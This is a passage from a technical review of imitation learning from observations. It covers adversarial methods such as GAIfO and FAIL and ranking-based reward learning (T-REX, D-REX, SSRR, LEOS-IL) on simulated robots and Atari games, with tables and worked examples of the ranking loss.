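| Demonstrator | 5,989 | 3,646 | 5,747 |

The bonus can limit the disagreement over actions even when the demonstrator's actions are unknown. In the corridor, the disagreement would be 2.3 for a learner that always jumped and 0.51 for one that mixed walking and jumping.

Yang and colleagues attribute IDDM's gains to reducing this disagreement, but that is probably not the whole explanation. On Ant, a learner that matched the demonstrator's transitions would have walked forward and scored well. GAIfO scored −1,415, so it failed to match even the transitions, and something must have gone wrong in training. The comparison between GAIfO and BCO is also unsettled, because BCO did better on all three tasks in the table, including Hopper, where Torabi and colleagues had found that GAIfO did better.

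### Why adversarial training is unstable

The policy and the discriminator train against each other, and the discriminator's task is often easier. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) describes how a discriminator that can identify all of the learner's transitions gives them nearly the same low reward, so the policy gets no indication of what to improve. The reward also changes whenever the discriminator does, so behaviour that earned a high reward earlier may not earn one later. In the paper's example, a simulated character learning a walking style with a related adversarial method got worse again after about 16 million training samples.

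NEAR avoids adversarial training by learning the reward before training the policy. It adds different amounts of random noise to the demonstrator's transitions and trains a network to estimate how close any transition is to the original data. Rewards learned with a lot of noise are useful even far from the demonstrations, so the policy starts with those and switches to more precise ones as it improves. NEAR's results were comparable to the adversarial method's.

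Other researchers have kept adversarial training but changed how it compares distributions. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This requires a distance between states, which the method learns from how the environment behaves. The method worked with a single observation-only trajectory.

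*PDM* (2026), a study of legged robots, traces the persistence of this problem to discriminators that rely on a few features that distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, such as differences between recorded motions and anything the simulated robot can produce. The study proposes training a policy to track the recorded motions, then showing the discriminator that policy's runs instead of the recordings. Both sets of examples then come from the same robot model and simulator, with random variation in the actions. In tests on a real robot, the resulting policy performed tasks that the comparison methods struggled with.

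### What Sun and colleagues proved

GAIfO comes with no guarantee that training will succeed. Sun and colleagues proved one for a different method, Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning (FAIL), under these assumptions:

- The task lasts H steps, and the learner has K possible actions at each one.
- The cost to minimise lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the final observation.
- The learner can practise, and the set of policies it chooses from, Π, includes the demonstrator's.
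- The set of discriminators, F, includes the function that gives the demonstrator's expected cost from each observation onwards.

FAIL learns a separate policy for each step. It learns the policy for step 1, freezes it, moves on to step 2, and so on. At each step it tries random actions and chooses the policy that brings the next observations closest to the demonstrator's at the same point in the run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected cost exceeds the demonstrator's by no more than about

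H²(ε + ε_F),

after a number of practice runs proportional to (HK/ε²) log(|Π||F|/δ), leaving out minor factors. The number of possible observations does not appear, so the result can apply to camera images. The number of actions does appear, and it can be large. Giving each of the cheetah's six torques just five settings would make K equal to 5⁶, or 15,625.

More practice reduces ε but not ε_F, which measures how far the discriminators fall short of expressing the predictions the method needs. ε_F is zero in some special cases, such as when small changes in the observation only slightly affect what happens next and what the demonstrator does. It is also zero if the demonstrator is available during training and can take over for a single step on request.

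Sun and colleagues proved that trying to eliminate ε_F by allowing every possible discriminator fails. Two batches of camera images will almost never have an image in common, even if the same policy produced both. A discriminator that can memorise images will therefore separate the batches perfectly, whether or not the policies differ. The set of discriminators has to be rich enough to detect real differences but too limited to memorise images.

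They also showed how much observations can help compared with having only a reward. In a family of tasks with two actions and 2^H − 1 states, any reinforcement learning method may need a number of runs that grows like 2^H. One observation-only demonstration reduces this to a multiple of H. With H = 20 steps, and ignoring constants, that means a few dozen runs instead of roughly a million. These tasks were designed to make the gap as large as possible.

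In experiments with a million practice steps, FAIL clearly beat a version of GAIL without actions on two tasks where success meant only reaching a target. GAIL's discriminator compared states averaged over the whole run, so it did not account for their order. On Swimmer, which has 100 steps instead of 50, GAIL was sometimes better. FAIL learns a separate policy for every step, which becomes demanding in long tasks such as a cheetah run of 1,000 steps.

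### Learning from recordings of mixed quality

GAIfO and FAIL both need new practice runs during training. In *Value from Observations*, Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025) studied a learner that has a fixed set of demonstrations without actions and a fixed set of recordings of its own runs, which include actions but may show poor performance. Their method, VfO, gives demonstration transitions a reward of 1 and the learner's transitions a reward of 0. Another version uses a discriminator's output as the reward.

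From an equal mixture of both collections, VfO learns a value V(s) for each state by making V(s) close to r + γV(s′). This formula contains no action, so the demonstrations can contribute. States that tend to lead to the demonstrator's states get high values. The policy then clones the actions in the learner's own recordings, giving each one the weight

exp[(r + γV(s′) − V(s)) / λ].

With λ = 1, an action that led to a state one point better than expected counts 2.7 times as much as one that led to no improvement. The learner copies those of its own actions that brought it closest to the demonstrator.

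Earlier tests usually mixed a demonstrator's runs, including the actions, with those of a random policy. Bloesch and colleagues consider this too idealised, because the learner mostly has to separate two very different kinds of run and copy the good ones. A robot collecting its own data has no perfect runs to copy. To imitate that situation, they cloned policies from between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations and recorded 1,000 runs of each policy. The resulting separate data sets, which they call SIBench, range from poor to good.

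The change of data reversed the ranking of the methods. With the old kind of mixture, an existing method called DILO reached the demonstrator's level in most cases when 200 of the 1,000 runs came from the demonstrator, and VfO did worse than plain cloning. On SIBench, DILO rarely improved on the policy that had produced the data, while VfO did nearly as well on Ant and HalfCheetah as a method trained with the true reward. All the methods did poorly on Hopper.

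Bloesch and colleagues then let the learner improve over 20 rounds, collecting 1,000 new runs in each. Starting from poor data, VfO again performed about as well as the method given the true reward on the simulated bodies. On Hopper, it levelled off at a return between 1,500 and 2,000. It also improved on two of three robot-arm tasks. With images and no repeated rounds, it showed some improvement on only one arm task, lifting a block. VfO has yet to be tested at large scale, and in every experiment the learner had the same body as the demonstrator.

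### Different bodies and camera views

If the learner and demonstrator have different bodies, P(s′|s, a) no longer cancels in the derivation above, and some of the demonstrator's transitions may be impossible for the learner. GAIfO will still reward the learner for attempting them. If the learner matches single states instead, it can reach the same positions by other transitions, but it may go round the circle the wrong way.

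Another option, as in Takahashi and colleagues' system, is to give less weight to transitions the robot can't make. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct transitions the robot had experienced. If the network reconstructs a demonstrated transition badly, the robot has probably done nothing like it, and the discriminator gives that transition less weight. As the robot gains experience, the discriminator gives substantial weight to more of the demonstrated transitions.

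They tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without exceeding a speed limit. When half the demonstrations were too fast, the weighting raised the success rate from 15% to 90%. When only two of the five demonstrated paths were feasible, it raised the success rate from 50% to 100%. The test penalized plain GAIfO heavily, because a run ended as soon as the point went too fast.

A wheeled robot and a walking person have different state variables. When the learner and demonstrator differ in this way, the learner needs either a translation from the demonstrator's states to its own or features that have the same meaning for both. Burnwal and colleagues note that matched examples of the two bodies in equivalent states are usually impractical to collect, so some methods learn the translation from unmatched recordings of other tasks. *Demo-JEPA* (2026) converts a video demonstration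 into a sequence of future states suited to the robot, which then plans its own actions to reach them.

A change of camera angle causes a similar problem even when the demonstrator and learner have the same body. If the demonstrator is filmed from the side and the learner from the front, a discriminator can tell them apart by the view alone, however well the learner moves. A common remedy is to train features that contain as little information as possible about whether a video shows the demonstrator or the learner. But removing too much of this information can also remove details that the task requires.

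### Why matching cannot beat the demonstrator

If the true reward depends only on the state, the expected return is

J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛ μ_π(s) r(s).

The policy enters this formula only through its state visitation distribution. If the learner and the demonstrator have the same distribution, they have the same return for any r. The same holds for rewards that depend on pairs of successive states if the pair distributions match.

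A learner whose state distribution nearly matches the demonstrator's earns nearly the same return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and the two distributions differ in where they place 1% of the probability. The returns then differ by at most one point out of a possible 100. The learner may earn a slightly higher return, but state matching treats any departure from the demonstrator's states as an error, even if it is an improvement. Bloesch and colleagues therefore do not expect VfO to outperform the demonstrator.

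When rewards depend on actions, a learner that matches the demonstrator's states can do better than the demonstrator, but only by luck. For example, if the demonstrator jumps along the whole corridor, a learner that walks can match every state and use less energy.

A learner that perfectly matches the pooled data from several demonstrators gets their average return. If half the runs score 2 and half score 10, the learner averages 6, because it has no ranking to show which runs it should match.

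## Obtaining a ranking of the demonstrations

A ranking orders the demonstrations from worst to best without needing a score for each. People can rank demonstrations by watching them. Researchers have also ranked a learner's attempts by date, produced rankings by adding random actions to a policy, and inferred skill from differences between demonstrators.

### What a ranking adds

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives an example with a single decision. Action *a* leads to state 1, *b* to state 2 and *c* to state 3. The demonstrator always picks *a*, so a reward of 1 for state 1 and 0 for the other two explains the behaviour perfectly. State 3 may be nearly as good as state 1, and state 2 very bad, but the learner cannot tell this from demonstrations of *a* alone. If the environment changes so that *a* leads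 to state 2, the learner has no reason to switch to *c*. If someone had ranked three runs, one through each state, the learned reward would have had to be higher for state 3 than for state 2.

The ranking helps here partly because it includes bad runs. These give the learner examples of what to avoid, which an expert's demonstrations lack.

Each comparison narrows down the possible rewards. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists features such as speed and w lists their weights. Adding up the features over a trajectory τ gives Φ(τ), and the return is w·Φ(τ). If τ₂ ranks above τ₁, the weights must satisfy

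w·(Φ(τ₂) − Φ(τ₁)) > 0.

For example, suppose the cheetah's features are its speed and how much it drags a foot. In run B, the cheetah is faster and drags its foot less than in run A, and B ranks higher. Either feature could explain this. In a third run, the cheetah is as fast as in B but drags its foot as much as in A. If this run also ranks above A, speed must affect the ranking, because the dragging is the same in both.

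The inequality rules out half of all possible weight directions. If every new comparison removed half of the remaining wrong candidates, k comparisons would leave 1/2ᵏ of them, and seven would remove over 99%. Brown and colleagues prove a result of this kind for random comparisons but note that nobody can obtain such comparisons in practice. Many comparisons in a real ranking are also redundant. Twelve ranked demonstrations yield 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours already imply the other 55.

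### Asking people to compare videos

In 2019, Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), a method for learning from ranked demonstrations. In most of their experiments, they ranked the demonstrations by true return, which a real user would not know. To test human rankings, they took 12 demonstrations of each of eight Atari games, recorded at different points in a PPO agent's training. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk read a short description of the game's goal, watched two videos side by side, and chose the better one or "Not Sure".

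The researchers collected six votes on each pair and used the most common answer. They dropped pairs where the vote was tied or the most common answer was "Not Sure", which left between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs.

| Game | Labels that matched the true order | Best demonstration | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253 |
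| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005 |

The learner beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Label accuracy was a poor guide to the outcome, since the learner succeeded in Beam Rider with 63% of labels correct, when guessing would have got 50%, and failed in Pong with nearly 80%. Wrong labels probably caused the failure in Enduro, where T-REX scored 587 with the true ranking. In Hero it scored zero even with the true ranking, so better labels would not have helped. Each score is the best of three training runs, so small differences mean little.

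Brown and colleagues ran a more controlled test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They started with the correct ranking of nine poor demonstrations and swapped neighbours at random. T-REX still performed well with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, or roughly five of the 36, and its performance declined gradually beyond that.

This figure may not carry over to human rankings. Neighbours in a ranking tend to be about equally good, so swapping them is a mild error. Crowd workers can also misjudge pairs that differ a lot, and their answers can contradict each other (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). However, T-REX succeeded in Beam Rider with 37% of the labels wrong.

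Crowd workers cast six votes on each of 66 pairs, or 396 votes per game. A 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues, which asks for comparisons throughout training, used 3,400 labels that a program generated from the true reward. T-REX also collects all its comparisons before the policy starts training, so nobody has to be available to answer questions during training. Brown and colleagues consider their crowd close to a worst case, because the workers had not given the demonstrations and some may have clicked at random.

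Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can now make these comparisons in place of people. However, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *SPEAR* that each query is expensive and that the models often decline to choose when two images are hard to tell apart. Their system therefore asks only about pairs that are informative and visibly different. Katkuri and Kawada (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, have the model rank a whole list at once.

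Smaller models are cheaper to run but less reliable. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), their labels were more accurate than chance on most robot tasks but close to chance on some. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, at least 80% of the labels favoured the second image in the pair. Showing each pair in both orders would expose this bias.

A single image can also leave out information needed for ranking. For example, the final frame of a cheetah's run does not show how fast it was going. *Robometer* (2026) compares its reward model, which was trained on robot trajectories, with a general model that saw only the final frames. On average, the reward model was 27% more accurate at picking the better trajectory.

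### Ranking a learner's attempts by date

If the demonstrator is still learning, its later attempts are probably better than its earlier ones, so they can be ranked by date without anyone having to judge them. Brown and colleagues tested this with three simulated robots. They saved a PPO learner's policy after every five training updates, recorded a run from each saved policy, and ranked later runs above earlier ones. The table compares the distance the robots covered after T-REX training with this ranking and with the true ranking.

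| Robot and number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | True ranking | Ranking by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

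Ranking by date beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases and beat the true ranking in four. In the eighth case, Ant with 40 demonstrations, the true ranking also failed to beat the best demonstration, so the dates were not the main problem. Some results varied a lot between runs, especially HalfCheetah with 24 demonstrations. Brown and colleagues write that ranking by date also beat BCO and GAIL everywhere except in that Ant case, but their detailed results show a second exception on Hopper with 18 demonstrations, where GAIL covered 12.6 and T-REX covered 11.2.

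The test was favourable because the researchers used the true return to choose which runs to include, and because a PPO learner practising one task tends to improve fairly steadily. People improve less predictably. A tennis player who changes her grip may play worse for a month before she plays better, and ranking her matches by date would place that month's matches above the better ones she played before it. The method also needs a record of somebody learning, but most video shows people doing things they already know how to do.

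### Making worse behaviour on purpose

When nobody can rank the demonstrations, a program can produce worse ones and rank those. Brown and colleagues call this method D-REX, for Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation. It works as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrations to get a policy.
2. Choose several noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each level, run the clone several times, replacing each action with a random one with probability ε.
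3. Rank each run above all runs that had more noise, and treat runs with the same noise as equal.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking, as in T-REX, and train a policy on it.

The ranking helps the learner separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. A feature that becomes more common as the noise increases probably lowers the true reward, while one that is equally common at every noise level probably has no effect.

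For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues started from a single demonstration of 1,000 steps and made five runs at each of 20 noise levels from 0 to 0.95. When comparing these runs, they discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made reward learning more stable. For Atari, they started from ten demonstrations and made 20 runs at each of five noise levels: 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The lowest Atari level is above zero because a clone that never acts at random can get stuck. In Breakout, for instance, it may lose a ball and never press the button that launches the next one.

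They checked the main assumption by measuring the true return of the noisy clones on two robots and seven Atari games. With little noise, the clones generally performed about as well as the average demonstration. As the noise increased, the average return fell almost steadily until it matched that of a random policy. Individual runs vary, so some pairs in the ranking will still be in the wrong order. The clone can also be poor from the start. In a separate comparison, the cheetah's clone had an average return of −116, compared with 188 for its demonstration.

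#### Counting wrong actions

Brown and colleagues also analyse mathematically how noise adds errors. Let T be the number of steps and β the probability that the clone's own choice is the best action. The clone gets to choose with probability 1 − ε. If there are many possible actions, a random one is almost never the best, so the learner takes the best action with probability β(1 − ε). The expected number of wrong actions is therefore

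T(1 − β(1 − ε)).

With T = 1,000 and β = 0.6, this gives 400 wrong actions without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. If there are only a few possible actions, random choices are sometimes right, so a fully random policy with four actions makes 750 errors instead of 1,000. Noise adds errors only if the clone does better than chance, meaning that β is greater than 1 divided by the number of actions.

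The formula assumes that each state has one best action, that β is the same in every state, and that one error does not make the next more likely. It counts wrong actions rather than measuring return. Brown and colleagues describe their analysis as a proof that more noise very probably means a lower return, but it does not show that more wrong actions lower the return. They add an upper limit on the loss that allows for compounding errors. This limit rises with ε, but the actual loss could stay the same or fall, so the evidence for a declining return comes from the measurements.

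A wrong action does more harm at some times than at others. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) gives the example of a robot that is idle for the first two seconds, when random actions do little harm. The paper also points out that a random policy is not the worst possible one. A cheetah applying random torques stays roughly where it is, but one that runs backwards gets a lower return. Adding noise may never make the cheetah run backwards, so D-REX may not learn how bad that is.

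#### Doing nothing

The Atari experiments needed examples of one kind of bad behaviour that noise did not produce. Without them, the learned reward often gave the player a small amount for staying alive, and the policy sometimes learned to sit at the start screen and collect this reward almost indefinitely.

Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four runs of 500 steps in which the player did nothing, and ranking them below all the others. This brings in some human knowledge about the task. Assuming that doing nothing is worst is reasonable for most games, but they acknowledge that it may be the best choice in a very risky situation.

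#### D-REX without recorded actions

D-REX's reward depends only on states, but as tested, the method does not learn from observations alone, because its first step trains a policy to copy recorded actions. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore groups it with methods that require action data.

Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the first step with a method such as BCO, which infers the missing actions, but they left this for future work. It could easily fail. In the T-REX experiments, BCO scored 0 in Seaquest and −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score. Adding noise to a clone that plays this badly cannot make it noticeably worse, so the resulting ranking is close to arbitrary. The substitution looks more promising for tasks on which BCO works well. A policy trained by state matching could also replace the clone.

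### Estimating how much worse each run is

A ranking leaves out how much better one run is than another. D-REX has the noise level of every run but uses it only to rank the runs. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) argues that this loses important information. It considers three runs with increasing noise and shows that, if the predicted returns of the best and worst runs are fixed, D-REX's training loss is lowest when the middle run's return is exactly halfway between them, whatever its noise level. The predicted returns of runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise would therefore have the same spacing as those of runs with 0%, 1% and 100%.

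The example with 1% noise overstates the problem. It treats the returns as three numbers that training can set freely, but D-REX computes each return by adding up the rewards of individual states. A run with 1% noise usually passes through much the same states as a run with none, so the two tend to get similar returns. In the robot experiments, D-REX would not have compared them, because their noise levels are too close.

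Chen and colleagues also measured how performance really declines. They trained policies on five Atari games and five simulated robots, and added different amounts of noise. The results closely followed an S-shaped curve,

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the noise level, c sets the size of the drop, k its steepness, x₀ the noise level at its midpoint, and y₀ the vertical position. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% for the spacing that Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX. These policies had been trained to perform well, however, and a clone of a poor demonstrator may decline differently.

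#### Self-Supervised Reward Regression

Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), fits such a curve without access to the true reward:

1. Apply adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to the demonstrations. This resembles GAIL, but it produces a rough reward function as well as a policy.
2. Run the policy with different amounts of noise and score each run with the rough reward.
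3. Fit the S-shaped curve to these scores, which smooths out some of the rough reward's errors.
4. Train a new reward R so that its total over each run is close to the curve's value at that run's noise level, by minimising the average of (ΣR − σ(η))².
5. Train a policy on the new reward.

The rough reward may be unreliable for noisy behaviour because AIRL trains it mostly on the current policy's runs. Chen and colleagues therefore developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise during this training too. Both versions of AIRL use the demonstrator's actions, so SSRR does not learn from observations alone either.

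The next table shows the correlation between the learned rewards and the true reward, where 1 is perfect. It gives each method's results with noisy runs from a cloned policy, as in the original D-REX, and with runs from Noisy-AIRL.

| Robot | D-REX, cloned policy | SSRR, cloned policy | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
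| Ant | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

With runs from the cloned policy, replacing the ranking with a fitted curve hardly mattered. On Hopper, nearly all the improvement came from using better runs. The curve made a large difference only on Ant with Noisy-AIRL, where D-REX did much worse than it had with the cloned policy. Chen and colleagues' objection to rankings therefore explains only part of SSRR's advantage. (Their introduction gives D-REX a correlation of 0.797 on Hopper, but that result used runs from ordinary AIRL.)

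They also switched off the rule that ends a run when Hopper or Ant falls over. With that rule in place, any constant positive reward would have correlated almost perfectly with the true return, because better runs last longer.

Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored 2.6 to 3.3 times as much as the best demonstration, compared with 1.3 to 1.8 times for D-REX. For each method, Chen and colleagues trained five rewards and used the one that best matched the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

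#### Table tennis and other ways to degrade a policy

SSRR also worked on a real robot arm learning a topspin shot in table tennis. The researchers guided the arm by hand through five mediocre shots. Completely random actions were unsuitable for this robot, so they instead added as many as eight smooth random disturbances to the joint speeds.

The trained policy returned the ball successfully 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL. Its shots were 32% faster than the demonstrations. The ball's downward acceleration, which reflects both gravity and spin, was 14% higher, and the paper reports a 40% gain in topspin. The speed and spin figures come only from ten successful shots. The experiment did not include D-REX.

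In their 2021 follow-up, Chen and colleagues tried to produce bad behaviour more systematically. They trained a separate AIRL policy for each level of quality, giving the worse ones fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a stronger penalty on the network's weights. With the weight penalty, the reward learned on the cheetah had a correlation of 0.996 with the true reward, and the resulting policy scored 8,022, compared with 2,853 for SSRR.

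On Ant, all three variants produced policies that scored below the average demonstration. This may be partly because a stronger penalty did not always make behaviour worse. AIRL performed well with penalties of 1 and 100 but acted randomly with a penalty of 10, so the assumed order was wrong. A ranking by noise at least has a known endpoint, because every policy is random at 100% noise.

### Inferring each demonstrator's skill

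If several people contributed demonstrations, a learner can also use the record of who gave each one. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents LEOS-IL, which infers each demonstrator's expertise, defined as the share of their state-action pairs that come from the optimal policy. LEOS-IL also estimates the probability that each pair came from that policy.

Suppose one demonstrator has an expertise of 90% and another of 10%, and both provide the same amount of data. Nine out of ten optimal pairs then come from the first demonstrator. A classifier trained to guess who produced each pair will therefore learn something about which pairs are optimal.

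LEOS-IL starts with random guesses at the expertise levels and uses them to convert the classifier's predictions into optimality scores. It then counts how many of each demonstrator's pairs score above 0.5, updates the expertise levels, and repeats. If the demonstrators all end up with nearly the same level, it starts again from new guesses. This process can separate good pairs from bad ones but may swap their labels, so an expert checks a few pairs at the end. Pan and colleagues used five checks and found that a single check worked about as well.

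The optimality score then provides the reward for reinforcement learning. As the policy improves, LEOS-IL updates the score using the policy's own runs.

Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with six demonstrators each. When expertise ranged from 10% to 90%, the estimates were off by less than half a percentage point on average. When it ranged from 5% to 15%, they were too high, falling between 15% and 25% for Ant's demonstrators, for example. The average estimates still ranked the demonstrators correctly.

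On four robots, LEOS-IL's policies scored much higher than those of the other methods that had to infer which data was good. With the wide range of expertise, it scored at least twice as much as any of those methods. On HalfCheetah, however, it scored 8,751, below the data's average of 9,989. The data also included the behaviour of a fully trained policy, which LEOS-IL did not match on any of the four robots, so the experiments do not show whether it can outperform its best demonstrator.

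Pan and colleagues argue that T-REX needs too much human supervision, and that D-REX assumes that all demonstrators are equally skilled and that noise always makes performance worse. They also object that both methods fix the reward before training the policy, which may then reach states the reward was never trained on. Updating the score during training has a real advantage here. The complaint about supervision is less convincing, since T-REX needed at most 66 comparisons per game and LEOS-IL also consults an expert. Pan and colleagues did not compare LEOS-IL with T-REX or D-REX in their experiments.

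LEOS-IL requires the user to specify what share of the data to treat as optimal, and Pan and colleagues set this to the true share. In the harder Ant test, where the true share was 10%, setting it to 20% reduced the score from 5,932 to 1,757. The method also assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour. The researchers built their test data this way, but real people differ in the mistakes they make.

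LEOS-IL needs recorded actions as well, because it scores state-action pairs. One could try scoring pairs of successive states instead, as GAIfO does, but Pan and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing a source

| Source of the order | Cost | Measured error | Main assumption | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 396 votes for 12 runs | 12% to 41% of pairs wrong | Viewers can recognise the better run | Not needed |
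| Dates | A record of someone learning | No figure for wrong pairs | Later attempts are better | Not needed |
| D-REX | Cloning and new runs | Average return fell almost steadily with noise | The clone is clearly better than random | Needed for cloning |
| SSRR | AIRL training and new runs | Curve explained 99.6% of variation for trained policies | Performance follows an S-shaped curve | Needed |
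| LEOS-IL | One to five expert checks | Skill overestimated when everyone is poor | Demonstrators differ in skill but share the same good and bad behaviour | Needed |

The practical ways to rank video without actions are human judgement, vision-language models and dates. For a dozen runs, human judgement is the safest choice, because comparing all 66 pairs takes little effort and does not depend on how the demonstrators learned. A hundred runs, however, would have 4,950 pairs. A sorting procedure that skips comparisons already implied by earlier ones could order them with fewer than 600, but a single wrong answer could then misplace a run, with no other comparisons to correct the error.

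Dates are worth using to rank the demonstrations if the recordings follow one learner improving at one task. A person can test this by comparing a few early runs with a few late ones, since those pairs should be the easiest to judge. If the late runs are not clearly better, the dates do not give a usable ranking.

If recorded actions are available and the clone performs well, D-REX can produce as many ranked runs as the learner's practice time allows. The user should still watch some runs at each noise level and add examples of any important bad behaviour that noise is unlikely to produce, such as standing still or running backwards.

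## Training a reward function from ranked observations

T-REX learns a reward function from ranked recordings of states. It trains a neural network to assign each state a reward, so that the total reward is higher for a better recording than for a worse one. For the cheetah, the input is the 17 numbers that describe its state. For an Atari game, the input is four consecutive screen images, which together show movement.

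### The loss

Let r(s) be the network's output for state s. The predicted return of a trajectory τ is the sum of these outputs:

S(τ) = Σ r(s), over all states s in τ.

Suppose τ₂ ranks above τ₁. T-REX converts the two predicted returns into a probability that τ₂ is the better run:

P = exp S(τ₂) / (exp S(τ₁) + exp S(τ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[S(τ₂) − S(τ₁)])).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to score items from paired comparisons. The second form shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the returns. Equal returns give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.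 A lead of 1 in predicted return corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Training adjusts the network to minimise a pairwise ranking loss,

L = −Σ log P, over all ranked pairs.

A pair adds almost nothing to the loss if the better run has a much higher predicted return. If the worse run's predicted return is higher by 3, P is 0.05 and the pair adds 3.05.

Each training step raises the rewards of states in the better run and lowers those of states in the worse run, in proportion to 1 − P. Pairs that the network already confidently ranks correctly therefore have little effect. A state that occurs equally often in both runs gets no net change, so the reward comes to depend on what distinguishes good runs from bad ones.

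The sum has no discount factor, so a fall at the start of a run counts as much as one at the end. PPO does discount when it later trains a policy on the reward, so the two stages weigh early and late events slightly differently.

### Why this stage needs no actions, simulator or policy

The loss uses only the recorded states and their ranking, without the demonstrator's actions or the learner's behaviour. Ng and Russell's procedure had to train a new policy in every round, whereas T-REX compares the better runs with the lower-ranked ones it already has. Brown and colleagues describe this as binary classification, in which the network predicts which of two recordings ranks higher. This stage can be finished before the learner is able to act in its environment, although training a policy afterwards takes both actions and practice.

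The ranking does not have to be complete, since a missing comparison only removes one term from the loss. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that a demonstrator could note whether each attempt was better or worse than the previous one. He also points out that standard software includes this loss as binary cross-entropy.

### A worked example

Suppose a walking robot's reward depends on two features, the distance it covers and the number of times it falls. There are three demonstrations, ranked A below B below C:

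- A covers 1 metre with 2 falls, written (1, 2).
- B covers 2 metres with 1 fall, (2, 1).
- C covers 3 metres with 1 fall, (3, 1).

With weights of (1, −1), the reward is 1 point per metre and −1 per fall. The predicted returns are 1 − 2 = −1 for A, 2 − 1 = 1 for B and 3 − 1 = 2 for C.

| Pair | Predicted returns | Probability of the correct order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A below B | −1 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
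| B below C | 1 and 2 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A below C | −1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The total loss is 0.49. The all-zero reward, which makes every demonstrator look optimal in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, has a much higher loss of 2.08, because every probability is 0.5 and each pair adds log 2, or about 0.69.

Training could start from the all-zero reward and find similar weights. That reward makes every probability 0.5, so each pair pushes the weights by half the difference in features, taken as the better run's minus the worse run's. The differences are (1, −1), (1, 0) and (2, −1), which add up to (4, −2), so the total push is (2, −1). A step half that long gives weights of (1, −0.5) and cuts the loss from 2.08 to 0.59. The weight on falls is already negative, although no one specified that falling is bad.

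With weights of (1, −1), a new run that covers 6 metres without falling has a predicted return of 6, three times that of the best demonstration. Ranking this run first is a simple example of reward extrapolation, because no demonstration went that far or avoided falling altogether. Training a policy on this reward therefore encourages it to outperform C, whereas training it to match C would not.

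However, very different weights can produce the same ranking. Weights of (1, 0.5), which reward falling, also put the three runs in the right order, with returns of 2, 2.5 and 3.5. Their loss is higher, at 0.99, so training favours the weights that penalise falls, but only because those weights separate the runs more widely. The learned function could similarly reward a third feature just because it happened to rise with the ranking.

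Fully minimising the loss does not guarantee good behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a task with one state and three actions in which the reward that minimises T-REX's loss on the comparisons leads to a suboptimal choice. The same counterexample applies to D-REX.

The loss also doesn't determine the size of the reward. Doubling the weights to (2, −2) keeps the order and lowers the loss to 0.15, and larger weights lower it further. Training would keep enlarging them, so in practice it has to stop after a set number of steps or penalize large weights.

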